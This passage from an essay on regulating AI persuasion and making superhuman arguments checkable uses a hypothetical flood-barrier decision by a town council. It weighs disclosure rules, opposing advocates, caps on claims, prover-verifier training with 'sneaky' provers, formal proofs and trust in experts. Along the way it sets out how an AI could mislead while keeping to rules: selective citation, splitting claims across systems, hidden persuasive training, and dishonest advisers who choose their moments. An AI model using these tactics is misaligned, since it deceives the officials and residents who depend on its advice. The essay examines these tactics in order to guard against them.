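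A council vote is less reassuring than an election, because councillors have a duty to read the argument and may vote soon afterwards, while its effect is fresh. But they will probably also hear from residents and local engineers, and nobody has shown that these results apply to officials who make decisions together.

### Disclosing the strongest contrary evidence

An obvious addition to the rule is a duty to tell the council about the strongest opposing evidence. Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that the democratic ideal of persuasion by the better argument works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

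How much the council gains depends on what the duty requires. The table shows several versions of the duty applied to the 20 reports, along with a cap of five reports.

| What the council sees | Odds for replacement | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Eight favourable reports | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |
| The same eight and one opposing report | 128 to 1 | 99.2% |
| Five favourable reports, under a cap | 32 to 1 | 97% |
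| Eight favourable and eight opposing reports | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| All 20 reports | 1 to 16 | 6% |

Disclosing a single opposing report makes almost no difference here, because the case against replacement consists of many modest reports. It would matter more if one piece of evidence were decisive, such as a load test result 1,000 times as likely if replacement is the wrong choice as if it is the right one. That result would lower the probability that replacement is right from 99.6 to about 20 per cent. Presenting equal numbers of reports on each side would also mislead, by making a record that leans against replacement look evenly split.

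A better duty would require the system to list all the relevant evidence it found, state how many items support each side and explain why it set any aside. None of the persuasion experiments described above tested such a duty.

An AI system could comply with the restriction and still mislead. It could present a weak report as the strongest objection and then refute it at length, or search only where favourable reports are likely to be. A construction company could also pay for twelve new reports that favour replacement, bringing an honest count to 20 to 12. If the company would have published only favourable results, those reports deserve very little weight, but a count alone wouldn't show this. The list should therefore include who paid for each report, and someone other than the system's developer should choose which contrary evidence gets the most attention.

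### Disclosing the intent to persuade

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether labelling a chatbot as AI makes it less persuasive. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that used facts and evidence to argue for a policy. One group saw no disclosure, one saw a prominent AI label, and one saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its persuasive goal.

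Without disclosure, the chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points. Labelling it as an AI made practically no difference (13.1 points), probably because 98 to 99 per cent of participants in every group recognised that they were talking to an AI. Revealing its instructions cut the effect to 6.3 points. That group learned the chatbot's position, its method and its order to conceal the goal all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The order to conceal may have aroused more suspicion than a plain statement of purpose would have.

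The disclosure made people more wary, but the experiment didn't test whether it made them better at telling good arguments from bad ones. If the disclosure halves the effect of good and bad arguments alike, it protects the council from bad advice only by making good advice less persuasive too.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that such a disclosure depends on what the deployer reports, and want it to be binding and open to audit. They also think its effect may weaken as people get used to it. A developer could describe the purpose vaguely, as "helping the council to decide", or train the persuasion into the model so that the instructions looked harmless. In the 2025 *Science* study, a second model trained on earlier conversations picked the most persuasive of at least twelve candidate replies. That process needn't appear in any instructions the council sees. A disclosure rule would have to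 cover training and the selection of replies, as Vargiu and Nai suggest when they call for transparency about training objectives.

### Appointing an opposing advocate

An opposing advocate has a reason to look for whatever the first system left out. If the advocate finds all twelve missing reports, the council sees the full record and reaches 6 per cent. If the advocate finds only six, the odds are still 4 to 1 in favour of replacement. The advocate therefore needs the same access to the archive as the first system, and enough time to use it.

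The two sides also need comparable means. A resident arguing against the system in person could not match the output of a machine that writes 294 words a second. A second AI system could, but the councillors might then face more than 70 claims instead of 37, with no better way to tell which were accurate. Earlier trials also suggest that debate between AI systems helps only judges above a certain level of ability.

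The persuasion experiments didn't test this arrangement, since each conversation had only one persuader. The simplest way to manipulate it is to choose a weak opponent. If one developer supplied both systems, it could also train them to avoid the same awkward subject. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related concern that companies could bias a debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides can use the best models. The council should choose the advocate itself and let residents submit evidence that neither system raised.

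### Capping the number or pace of claims

The slowed-down AI systems in the comparison with experts are the closest thing to a test of a cap. The limits reduced their persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or about 30 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered. The slowed systems still moved opinions as much as coached debaters did. People also felt they had learned less from the slowed systems and rated their arguments as weaker. A cap may therefore remove useful information as well as excess.

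A cap also doesn't stop an AI system from citing selectively. A system limited to five reports will cite five favourable ones, and a council that takes them as the full record will still reach 97 per cent. The rule should exempt contrary evidence from the cap, because otherwise the developer can use the cap to justify leaving it out.

The system can get around a cap on words by packing more claims into each sentence, and a cap on claims by joining several into one, as it can with a limit on steps. A developer could also spread 40 claims over four conversations, or send the same councillor messages from several systems that appear unconnected. To prevent this, the cap would have to apply to everything one sponsor sends about one decision, and the council would need to know who the sponsor is.

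A waiting period would delay the decision without restricting what anyone may say. The AI system could submit its full case with all its sources, and the council could agree not to vote for a month. Opponents would have time to search the archive, and some of the immediate persuasive effect would wear off, although the effect of a sound argument might fade just as quickly.

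## Making arguments beyond human ability checkable

Finding an answer is often much harder than checking it. Suppose an AI system searches billions of repair schedules for the flood barrier and finds one that costs €7 million and never closes the coast road for more than a day. No person could have done the search, but the town council's clerk can confirm both facts in an afternoon. Confirming that no cheaper schedule exists is much harder, because that claim covers every schedule the system rejected or never tried.

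People can therefore check some arguments they could never have found, provided the AI system supplies something that settles the matter and that a weaker checker can follow. The prospects for this are best in mathematics and worst in ethics. In every subject, the system has to write clearly enough for a less capable reader, and training it only to be right may not teach it to do so.

### Prover-verifier games

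In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to teach this skill through a game between two language models. The stronger model, called the prover, writes solutions, and the weaker model, called the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The researchers used grade-school mathematics problems, so they knew the right answers.

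They gave the prover one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned rewards for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The researchers trained a fresh verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using solutions that provers had written in earlier rounds.
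2. They trained the prover in both roles against this verifier until the sneaky solutions were as convincing as the correct ones. The next verifier then learned from those sneaky solutions.

The aim is to approach completeness and soundness, two properties from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. Completeness means that the helpful prover always solves the problem and the verifier always accepts its solution. Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong answer. Real models only come close to these properties, and Kirchner and colleagues could test soundness only against the attacks they tried.

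For comparison, they trained a prover only to get right answers. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and eventually its solutions were largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

The game avoided this. As the rounds went on, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, even though the prover had been trained only to convince a small language model. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as they had been before training, and many more of them were correct.

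However, the helpful prover solved 60 per cent of the problems, while the one trained purely for correctness solved 80 per cent, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). This gap of 20 percentage points is the legibility tax, the accuracy lost when developers train an AI system to produce answers that a weaker verifier can check.

The sneaky prover also improved. Its mistakes became subtler and contractors caught fewer of them, although this result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws. A developer who uses this method ends up with a system that is good at writing convincing wrong solutions, and a regulator would want to know what happens to it.

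Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to judge. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the prover was weak and hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause, but they suspect that some verifiers are too weak to check a much stronger prover. If so, the method may stop working for human readers as AI systems become more capable.

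### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated the tax, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggested having one model find the answer in whatever way worked best and another rewrite the solution for the checker.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first train a solver to get right answers, then leave it unchanged. Next they train a translator to rewrite each solution in a form the verifier can judge. The translator must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which has access to the correct answer, tries to write convincing solutions that end in a wrong one.

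Their theorem concerns an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy, the translators respond as well as they can, and neither side would gain by changing. At any such equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts all of the translator's correct solutions and rejects every wrong one, whoever wrote it. Any combination of strategies with these properties is also an equilibrium. If the solver is wrong, the translator passes on the wrong answer and the verifier rejects it.

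The proof assumes that a perfect verifier exists. But a verifier that can tell every right answer from every wrong one might have the answers built in, and then it wouldn't need to read the solutions. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the translation gives anyone a reason to believe the answer.

Kim and Lee used a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, as solver and translator, and a smaller model as verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0 per cent right and the translator 56.9 per cent, so there was almost no tax. The prover in their version of the ordinary game got only 22.3 per cent right. That comparison may exaggerate the benefit of a separate translator, because the ordinary prover had no chance to work out the problem before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the tax. They didn't test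 the translations on people.

One of the study's sample problems shows a further weakness. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator works out 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, and gives the correct answer, 168, without writing out the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps and answers 126. A checker who judged only the written steps would approve both solutions. "Faithful" in this study means only that the final answer matches the solver's, so the training didn't require the translator to include every step. Under a step-by-step checkability rule, the correct solution should fail until the translator includes the addition.

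### Whether the argument must show how the system found the answer

Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability. A legible solution is one a reader can verify, and an explanation describes how the model actually reasoned. A system can provide either without the other.

A person can check a proof if it is legible. If every inference is valid, the proof holds whether its author found it by insight, by trying a billion combinations or by working backwards from the answer, so a checkability rule doesn't need to cover how the proof was found.

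When an argument rests on evidence, however, a translator that starts from a fixed answer can choose what to present. Suppose the solver favours replacing the barrier because of a pattern it found in the records of thousands of rivers. The translator can't explain this pattern to a councillor, so it cites only the engineering reports that also favour replacement. The council gets a selective case and learns nothing about the pattern.

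No inspector can reliably confirm the solver's real reasoning, so the drafter could require the developer to disclose that a translator wrote the argument after the solver chose its answer. The council would then know to test the translator by having it argue for patching too.

Safety is another reason to keep the solver and the translator separate. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's reasoning to be legible may make the model less accurate and encourage it to hide its intentions. With a separate translator, the developer can avoid training the solver's reasoning for legibility and keep a copy of that reasoning for inspectors.

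### Formal proof

Well before language models existed, mathematicians argued about proofs too long for people to check. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions have the same colour. They used a computer to work through well over a thousand cases, and critics asked whether an argument that no person could survey was a proof at all. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof assistant could check, so mathematicians no longer had to trust Appel and Haken's program.

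A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that checks every inference in a proof written in a formal language. If Lean accepts a proof that has no gaps and no extra assumptions, the conclusion follows from the standard axioms, and people can rely on it without understanding the proof. Small doubts don't add up, even over a million inferences, because Lean leaves practically no doubt about any of them.

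A person must still confirm that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose an AI system proves in Lean that every weld on a list is sound. If the list is empty, the statement is true and Lean will accept the proof, although nobody has inspected any welds. Programmers call a formal description of what someone wants a specification, and the specification gap is the difference between that description and what the person wants. Reading the statement usually takes far less time than reading the proof, but the reader must know both Lean and the subject, and must look up the definitions the statement depends on.

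### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI has tested on a large scale how well mathematicians can check an AI system's proofs. In August 2026 it published solutions to ten longstanding problems, with complete Lean proofs of all ten (Quartz, 2026). On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 groups of related results, which the model produced after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites figures from the company's repository showing that only about 42 per cent of the main results in this release had Lean proofs.

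Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

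Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. Mathematicians have to check those by reading them, and OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that without expert review it is hard to establish whether research-level proofs are correct.

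Expert review is slow when the papers are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Mathematicians cited by Infobae think understanding all the material could take months or years. Lean can confirm a result in the meantime, but it doesn't make the paper clearer. The number of papers adds to the difficulty, as McKenna's account of AI arguments would predict.

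OpenAI also said that a single AI agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland treats such claims as unverified until the company releases the model. Mathematicians can still check the proofs, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it.

### When the formal proof doesn't match the claim

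A written argument can be wrong even when Lean accepts a formal version of it, because the translation into Lean may correct the error. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this with the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a false proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. When they asked a chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the resulting valid proof.

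They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI published the solution in September with Lean code. The paper bounds a certain number of derivatives of one function using four more derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem uses five more, so it is weaker. The Lean code also proves another of the paper's bounds in a different form and by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

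Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could faithfully translate every mathematical text into code. They conclude that resolving all the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem. No program can solve that problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. The result concerns all possible texts, so mathematicians may still be able to compare one paper with its code.

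How much such a mismatch matters depends on what the reader relies on. If the council needs only the conclusion, a Lean proof of it is enough, even if the proof differs from the written argument. But a checkability rule applies to the argument that persuades the councillors, and they will read the written one. If they also rely on its intermediate claims, such as how much load a gate can bear, someone has to check those claims separately.

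Announcing a result can also go wrong. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another prize problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underpins modern particle physics. A committee of five physicists withheld the 1,147-page proof while they checked it, then released it with the Lean code.

The mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the result doesn't solve that part of the problem. The official description excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless the author also establishes further properties, and Woit writes that OpenAI hasn't done so. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he writes that the committee's assessments of this result mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. The announcement could still mislead even if the code agreed perfectly with the paper. Woit is a fierce critic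 of OpenAI, but other mathematicians can test this objection by comparing the formal statement with the prize rules.

If the council receives a Lean proof about its barrier, it should therefore appoint someone independent of the developer to compare the formal statement with the sentence the councillors will read.

### Code, measurements and forecasts

Code comes closest to mathematics in how well it can be checked. Kirchner and colleagues illustrate the need for legibility with a very capable AI system that writes efficient code people can't follow. The council's delegate could run such code on thousands of test cases, or use a proof assistant to check it against a specification. The specification gap applies to code too. A program that closes the flood gates whenever the gauge reads above four metres may meet its specification and still leave them open if the gauge freezes at three.

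Rewriting an argument about the physical world can't supply observations that nobody has made. A translator can tell the hydrologist which records matter and how to repeat a calculation, and an engineer can cut a sample of steel from the barrier and test it. But nobody can repeat a river reading from 1950, so anyone checking the argument has to trust whoever took it.

A statistician can check a forecast's derivation now, but only later events can test the forecast itself. Suppose one system puts the yearly chance of a flood above the barrier at 1 per cent and another at 2 per cent. A decade without such a flood has a probability of 90 per cent under the first forecast and 82 per cent under the second, so it would hardly help the council choose between them. If the systems made the same forecasts for 100 independent rivers, the first would predict about ten floods over the decade and the second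 about twenty, so counting the floods would help the council much more. The council would still have to trust that its own river behaves like the others.

Training a prover in these subjects also requires known answers, so Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They suggest that legibility learned in subjects with known answers might carry over to others, but they trained on only one set of mathematics problems and didn't test whether it does.

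### Philosophy and ethics

The lack of known answers is most serious in philosophy. If a developer can't tell right answers from wrong ones, they can't reward a helpful prover for being right or a sneaky one for being wrong, and can only reward both for being convincing.

Kirchner and colleagues tried this in mathematics. They rewarded the prover only for the verifier's approval and continued each round until fewer than a fifth of the prover's answers were correct. They then used the known answers to train a better verifier. In ethics, a prover could go wrong in the same way, but nobody could measure it, and there would be no known answers for correcting the verifier.

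Michael Dickens, who proposed that AI systems write proofs in moral philosophy, worries that even a friendly AI system could persuade people of a badly mistaken ethical view. If developers ask professional philosophers to grade its arguments, the system will learn to persuade philosophers, which isn't the same as being right. He accepts that formal proofs would help with only some questions. He also sketches a training method that penalises a system for winning approval that is provably mistaken, but he thinks it probably wouldn't work because the system would have to apply what it learned from provable cases to questions where nobody can prove an answer.

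Wei Dai asked whether defences against AI manipulation can work where nobody clearly knows which arguments are good. He traces the problem to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. He would like AI systems to use a true theory of metaphilosophy to help people find errors in their philosophical reasoning, and he wants a pause in AI development, presumably for decades, until someone has found such a theory.

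One critic replied that many people would judge such a theory by whether it contradicted what they already believed. Changing their minds might then take tactics that would work just as well for false beliefs. Another critic suspected that there might be no good theory. Dai accepted both possibilities, but answered that a better understanding of metaphilosophy might help people decide what to do about those who rejected it. He would find it strange if no theory existed, because there would then be no agreed way to judge even questions about the nature of mathematics.

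People can check parts of these arguments. A philosopher can find a contradiction or an invalid inference in an ethical argument, and a hydrologist can correct its facts. But opposing arguments can both pass these checks. One argument presented to the council might start from the premise that a person living in the town in eighty years matters as much as one living there today, and another from the premise that a council owes more to its present residents. Given the same facts about the barrier, a valid argument could lead from the first premise to replacing it and from the second to patching it, and Lean could check every inference in both.

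Mathematics also rests on unproved axioms, but mathematicians largely agree on which ones to use. The councillors may disagree about these value premises, and if the AI system defends one of them brilliantly, they can check the defence only by asking whether it convinced them. I think this is the strongest reason for a rule requiring the system to state value premises openly and let the council choose between them.

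### What someone can check in each subject

| Subject | What someone can check | Who can check it | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Every inference in a formal proof, and the meaning of the formal statement | A proof assistant for the inferences, a mathematician for the statement | The written argument, if nobody has compared it with the formal proof |
| Code | Results on test cases, or agreement with a specification | A test program, a proof assistant or a programmer | That the tests or specification cover everything users need |
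| Empirical claims | Records, calculations and measurements that someone can repeat | A clerk for the records, a scientist or engineer for the rest | Old measurements, and the completeness of the evidence |
| Forecasts | The derivation now, and accuracy over many cases later | A statistician | That the future case resembles the past ones |
| Ethics | Factual premises, consistency and valid inference | Experts on the facts, a philosopher or a proof assistant for the logic | The value premises |

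## What the rule costs in useful advice, and possible exceptions

Suppose the AI system has forecast floods on hundreds of rivers and is nearly always right, but no hydrologist the council can hire can explain why. Its recommendation to replace the flood barrier is uncheckable advice, meaning advice that may be right but whose grounds neither the addressee nor an available delegate can verify. A strict checkability rule would keep this advice from the council. This loss is in addition to the accuracy that systems lose when developers train them for legibility, and the sound but delicate arguments that a stability test rejects.

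### Relying on experts without understanding them

People often follow advice they can't check. Few patients, for example, can assess their doctor's reasons for a diagnosis. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that such deference can be rational. On his view, if the doctor has good reasons for the diagnosis and the patient has good reasons to believe that she does, the patient's belief is justified even if he could never follow her reasoning.

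Hardwig's main argument is that if people needed to have the evidence for everything they believed, most of their beliefs would be irrational. The members of a complex society together know far more than any one of them could learn, so the more they discovered, the less rational each would become. Someone who insisted on thinking for himself about everything would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who deferred.

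He also doubts that laypeople can do much to check experts, because good questions expose only the more obvious quacks, and a person who asks one expert about another still depends on experts. By the same reasoning, using a delegate only changes whom the councillors have to trust.

Hardwig's argument covers only claims for which there is evidence, so it gives the councillors no reason to defer on how to weigh future residents' safety against taxes today. It also requires them to have good reason to believe that the expert has carried out a sustained inquiry. A hydrologist's training and published work can provide that reason. But an AI system can describe an inquiry it never made, so its own account is weak evidence that the inquiry took place.

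Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. A juror who didn't see a crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight, and Goldman looks for similar evidence about experts. He lists five kinds:

- the arguments the experts give, and how well they answer each other
- whether other experts agree with them
- what people qualified to assess them think, including the bodies that award qualifications
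- their interests and biases
- their past records.

Most of these are weaker evidence about an AI system than about a person. A system that writes quickly and fluently can seem to win an exchange whichever side it is on. Agreement among three chatbots means little if they learned the same mistake from the same data. Goldman similarly gives no weight to agreement among followers who believe whatever their guru tells them. An independent audit could replace a qualification, although the council would have to judge the auditor. The council can also ask who pays the developer, but training can give a system biases that its developer never wanted. The remaining evidence is the system's record, which the council can test if someone eventually learns the right answers.

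The two philosophers also define an expert differently. For Hardwig, an expert is someone who has done the relevant inquiry, because people often can't tell whose views are true. Goldman requires a substantial body of true beliefs and the ability to answer new questions correctly. His definition suits an AI system better, because a clerk can score the system's forecasts without knowing whether what it did counts as inquiry.

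### Experts who drop their best reasons

A demand for reasons can also make advice worse. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her BBC Reith Lectures that transparency leads people to hide their real reasons and invent others for the public. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen thinks the result can be worse when experts are too honest or too closely watched to invent reasons, since they may then act only on reasons the public can understand and lose much of the expertise that made them worth consulting.

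Suppose an engineer who has maintained a town's flood gates for thirty years thinks the east gate is failing because it sounds wrong when it closes. He can't describe the sound well enough to convince a councillor. Under a strict version of the rule, he might offer a weak argument about rust instead, or say nothing until the gate fails. An AI system trained under the same rule could learn to ignore any pattern it can't explain, even when the pattern predicts failures well.

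An expert's unspoken reasons can also include prejudice or a friendship with a contractor, and the duty to justify a recommendation makes these harder to act on too. Nguyen's argument is about transparency to people without expertise. If the rule allows delegates, a second engineer can listen to the gate, and the loss is limited to reasons that no available expert can recognise. Those may be a small part of what an engineer knows but a large part of what a very capable AI system knows.

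### Trust earned by results

Doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies mood. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues that accuracy should usually matter more than explanation when doctors use AI systems. Because medical theories have often been wrong, he would rather have careful tests of how well a system performs a particular task than an explanation of how it works.

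One reply is that a model can score well on a test by using a pattern that would be dangerous to act on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. This was true in the hospital records, because doctors had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that kept them alive. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the model's rule.

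Cynthia Rudin disputes the trade-off in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), arguing that for many problems with well-organised data, a model people can understand is about as accurate as one they can't. Where she is right, the council loses little accuracy by insisting on the understandable model. But the developer may have no reason to build it unless a rule requires it.

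A test also has to match the place where people will use the system. Wong and colleagues (2021) examined a commercial system that warned American hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the hospital they studied, it missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and performed substantially worse than its developer had reported. This supports London's demand for testing more than a demand for explanations, because it took an independent test to reveal the failure.

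Weather forecasting is a stronger case for trusting results. GraphCast, a neural network that Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2023, was trained on decades of past weather. It beat the leading physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. In February 2025 the Centre began using its own machine-learning model for daily forecasts, alongside the physics-based one. Forecasters could accept these systems without following their reasoning because they could check forecasts against the weather within days, thousands of times a year, but the council will never have a record like that for flood barriers.

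### Rivals who can use what they cannot prove

A rule that binds only some parties puts them at a disadvantage. In *Inaccessible Information* (2020), Paul Christiano considers knowledge that an AI system may have but that people can neither check directly nor infer from what they can check. For example, a model that predicts what someone will say next might also represent in detail what she is thinking. Its developers can score its predictions against what she says, but they have no comparable way to score a report of her thoughts.

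Christiano worries that if people can use only the part of their AI systems' knowledge that they can check, they may lose ground to an AI system that seeks influence for itself. Such a system can use everything it knows, because it doesn't have to justify its plans to anyone.

Human rivals could gain the same advantage. Suppose a property company's AI system predicts, on grounds nobody can verify, that the barrier will fail. The company can sell its riverside land the next morning, but the rule forbids the council's system from recommending a new barrier on the same evidence. How much this hurts the council depends on how often such predictions are right, because a company that acts on wrong ones will lose money and the council will have avoided the same mistake.

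### An invented calculation

Suppose the council faces 100 decisions. An honest adviser would be right in 90 of them, and the council alone would be right in 70. Forty of the adviser's recommendations are checkable. Both are equally accurate on checkable and uncheckable matters, so a council that follows only the checkable recommendations and decides the rest itself can expect

0.9 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 36 + 42 = 78

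right decisions. With an honest adviser, the rule therefore costs 12.

Suppose a dishonest adviser is as accurate as an honest one where someone can check, but wrong in all 60 of the other cases. A council that trusted it completely would be right 36 times. If q is the probability that the adviser is dishonest, complete trust gives an average of 90 − 54q right decisions, while the rule gives 78 whether or not the adviser is honest. The rule therefore gives more right decisions on average when q is greater than 12/54, or about 22 per cent.

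The break-even point has a simple form:

q = (h − c) / (h − d),

where h, c and d are the shares of uncheckable decisions that an honest adviser, the council alone and a dishonest adviser would get right. The number of uncheckable decisions doesn't appear. If only ten recommendations were checkable, the rule would cost 18 right decisions instead of 12, but it would also prevent more harm, and the break-even point would still be 22 per cent.

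The other assumptions matter much more, as the table shows. Each row changes one of them.

| Change to the example | The rule pays if the chance of dishonesty is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 22% |
| The council alone is right half the time | 44% |
| The council alone is right 85% of the time | 6% |
| An honest adviser is right in only 80% of uncheckable cases | 12.5% |
| A dishonest adviser is wrong in only half of uncheckable cases | 50% |
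| Without the rule, nobody checks anything and a dishonest adviser is wrong in all 100 cases | 13% |
| A deliberate mistake does five times as much harm as an honest one | 4% |

In the last row, an honest adviser makes six ordinary mistakes in the 60 uncheckable cases and the council makes 18, while a dishonest adviser does as much harm as 300 ordinary mistakes. The rule then reduces expected harm if the chance that the adviser is dishonest is above 12/294, or about 4%, so even a small suspicion would justify it. A dishonest adviser might well do this much harm, because it can choose the worst option, and an honest mistake is unlikely to be the worst one.

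A careful liar would rarely mislead the council. If it did so in only six of the 60 uncheckable cases and was 90 per cent accurate in the other 54, it would be right about 49 times, compared with 42 for the council alone. On a simple count, the council should therefore trust even an adviser it knows to be dishonest. But if each of those six decisions matters as much as ten of the others, the rule gives better results once the chance that the adviser is dishonest exceeds 42 per cent. The drafter should therefore weigh decisions by their stakes.

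"Dishonest" can also cover a system that isn't trying to deceive but has learned to say whatever people approve of. Such a system would also be reliable only where someone could correct it. Nobody knows how to measure q for an AI system, which makes it the weakest part of the calculation. The council can at least work out the break-even value of q and ask whether it is confident that the true value is lower.

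### Labelled advice without persuasion

In the calculation, the council either follows each uncheckable recommendation or never receives it. A milder rule could let the AI system state its recommendation and its confidence, labeled as resting on unverified grounds, but not argue for the recommendation.

This could help even when the council shouldn't simply follow the advice. Suppose each decision has two options and the adviser has a 30 per cent chance of being dishonest, in which case it is always wrong. Overall, the adviser has a 63 per cent chance of being right, compared with the council's 70. If their mistakes are independent, however, the council is about 80 per cent likely to be right when the adviser agrees with it and only 58 per cent likely when it doesn't. The council should still follow its own judgement, but it now knows which decisions to check again.

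The label may not reduce the recommendation's influence. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, labelling a chatbot as AI made almost no difference to how persuasive it was. The councillors might also take a bare "85 per cent confident" more seriously than a long argument whose weaknesses they could see. They could protect themselves by recording their own view and reasons before opening the recommendation. The system should also have to answer every question on a fixed list set by the council, because otherwise it could influence the outcome by answering selectively.

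### Proposed Rule 707 and admission by reliability

American courts have considered a different exception, under which evidence from a machine may count if the party offering it shows that the machine is reliable. In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to use sufficient facts and reliable methods, and to apply those methods reliably to the case. The rule also covers an AI tool that an expert uses, but it doesn't clearly cover a witness who pressed a button and read out the result. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who says no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

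Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to AI output that a party offers without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the version that the federal judiciary's evidence committee revised in May 2026. The party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice.

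The committee's draft note is a useful model for a licence because it lists what the court should look for. The training data should represent the people or things in the case, and the validation should have taken place in sufficiently similar circumstances. The court should ask whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether the opposing party has had access to it, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output.

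The note also says that if nobody can explain a system, the court should usually find that the party offering the evidence hasn't shown the method to be reliable. But an expert may still show that it is reliable by describing how the developer trained the system and proving a low error rate. So under the draft, courts could admit some uncheckable conclusions, as long as someone could check the evidence for trusting them.

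A jury couldn't then test the machine as it can test a witness. The committee thinks nobody can cross-examine an AI process, so the hearsay rule, which exists largely to protect cross-examination, is probably no help. The title of Bellin's article, *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, suggests that the rule could help. The committee's claim fits a facial-recognition program better than a chatbot, which can answer questions, though its answers may be consistent and still wrong. The draft note suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

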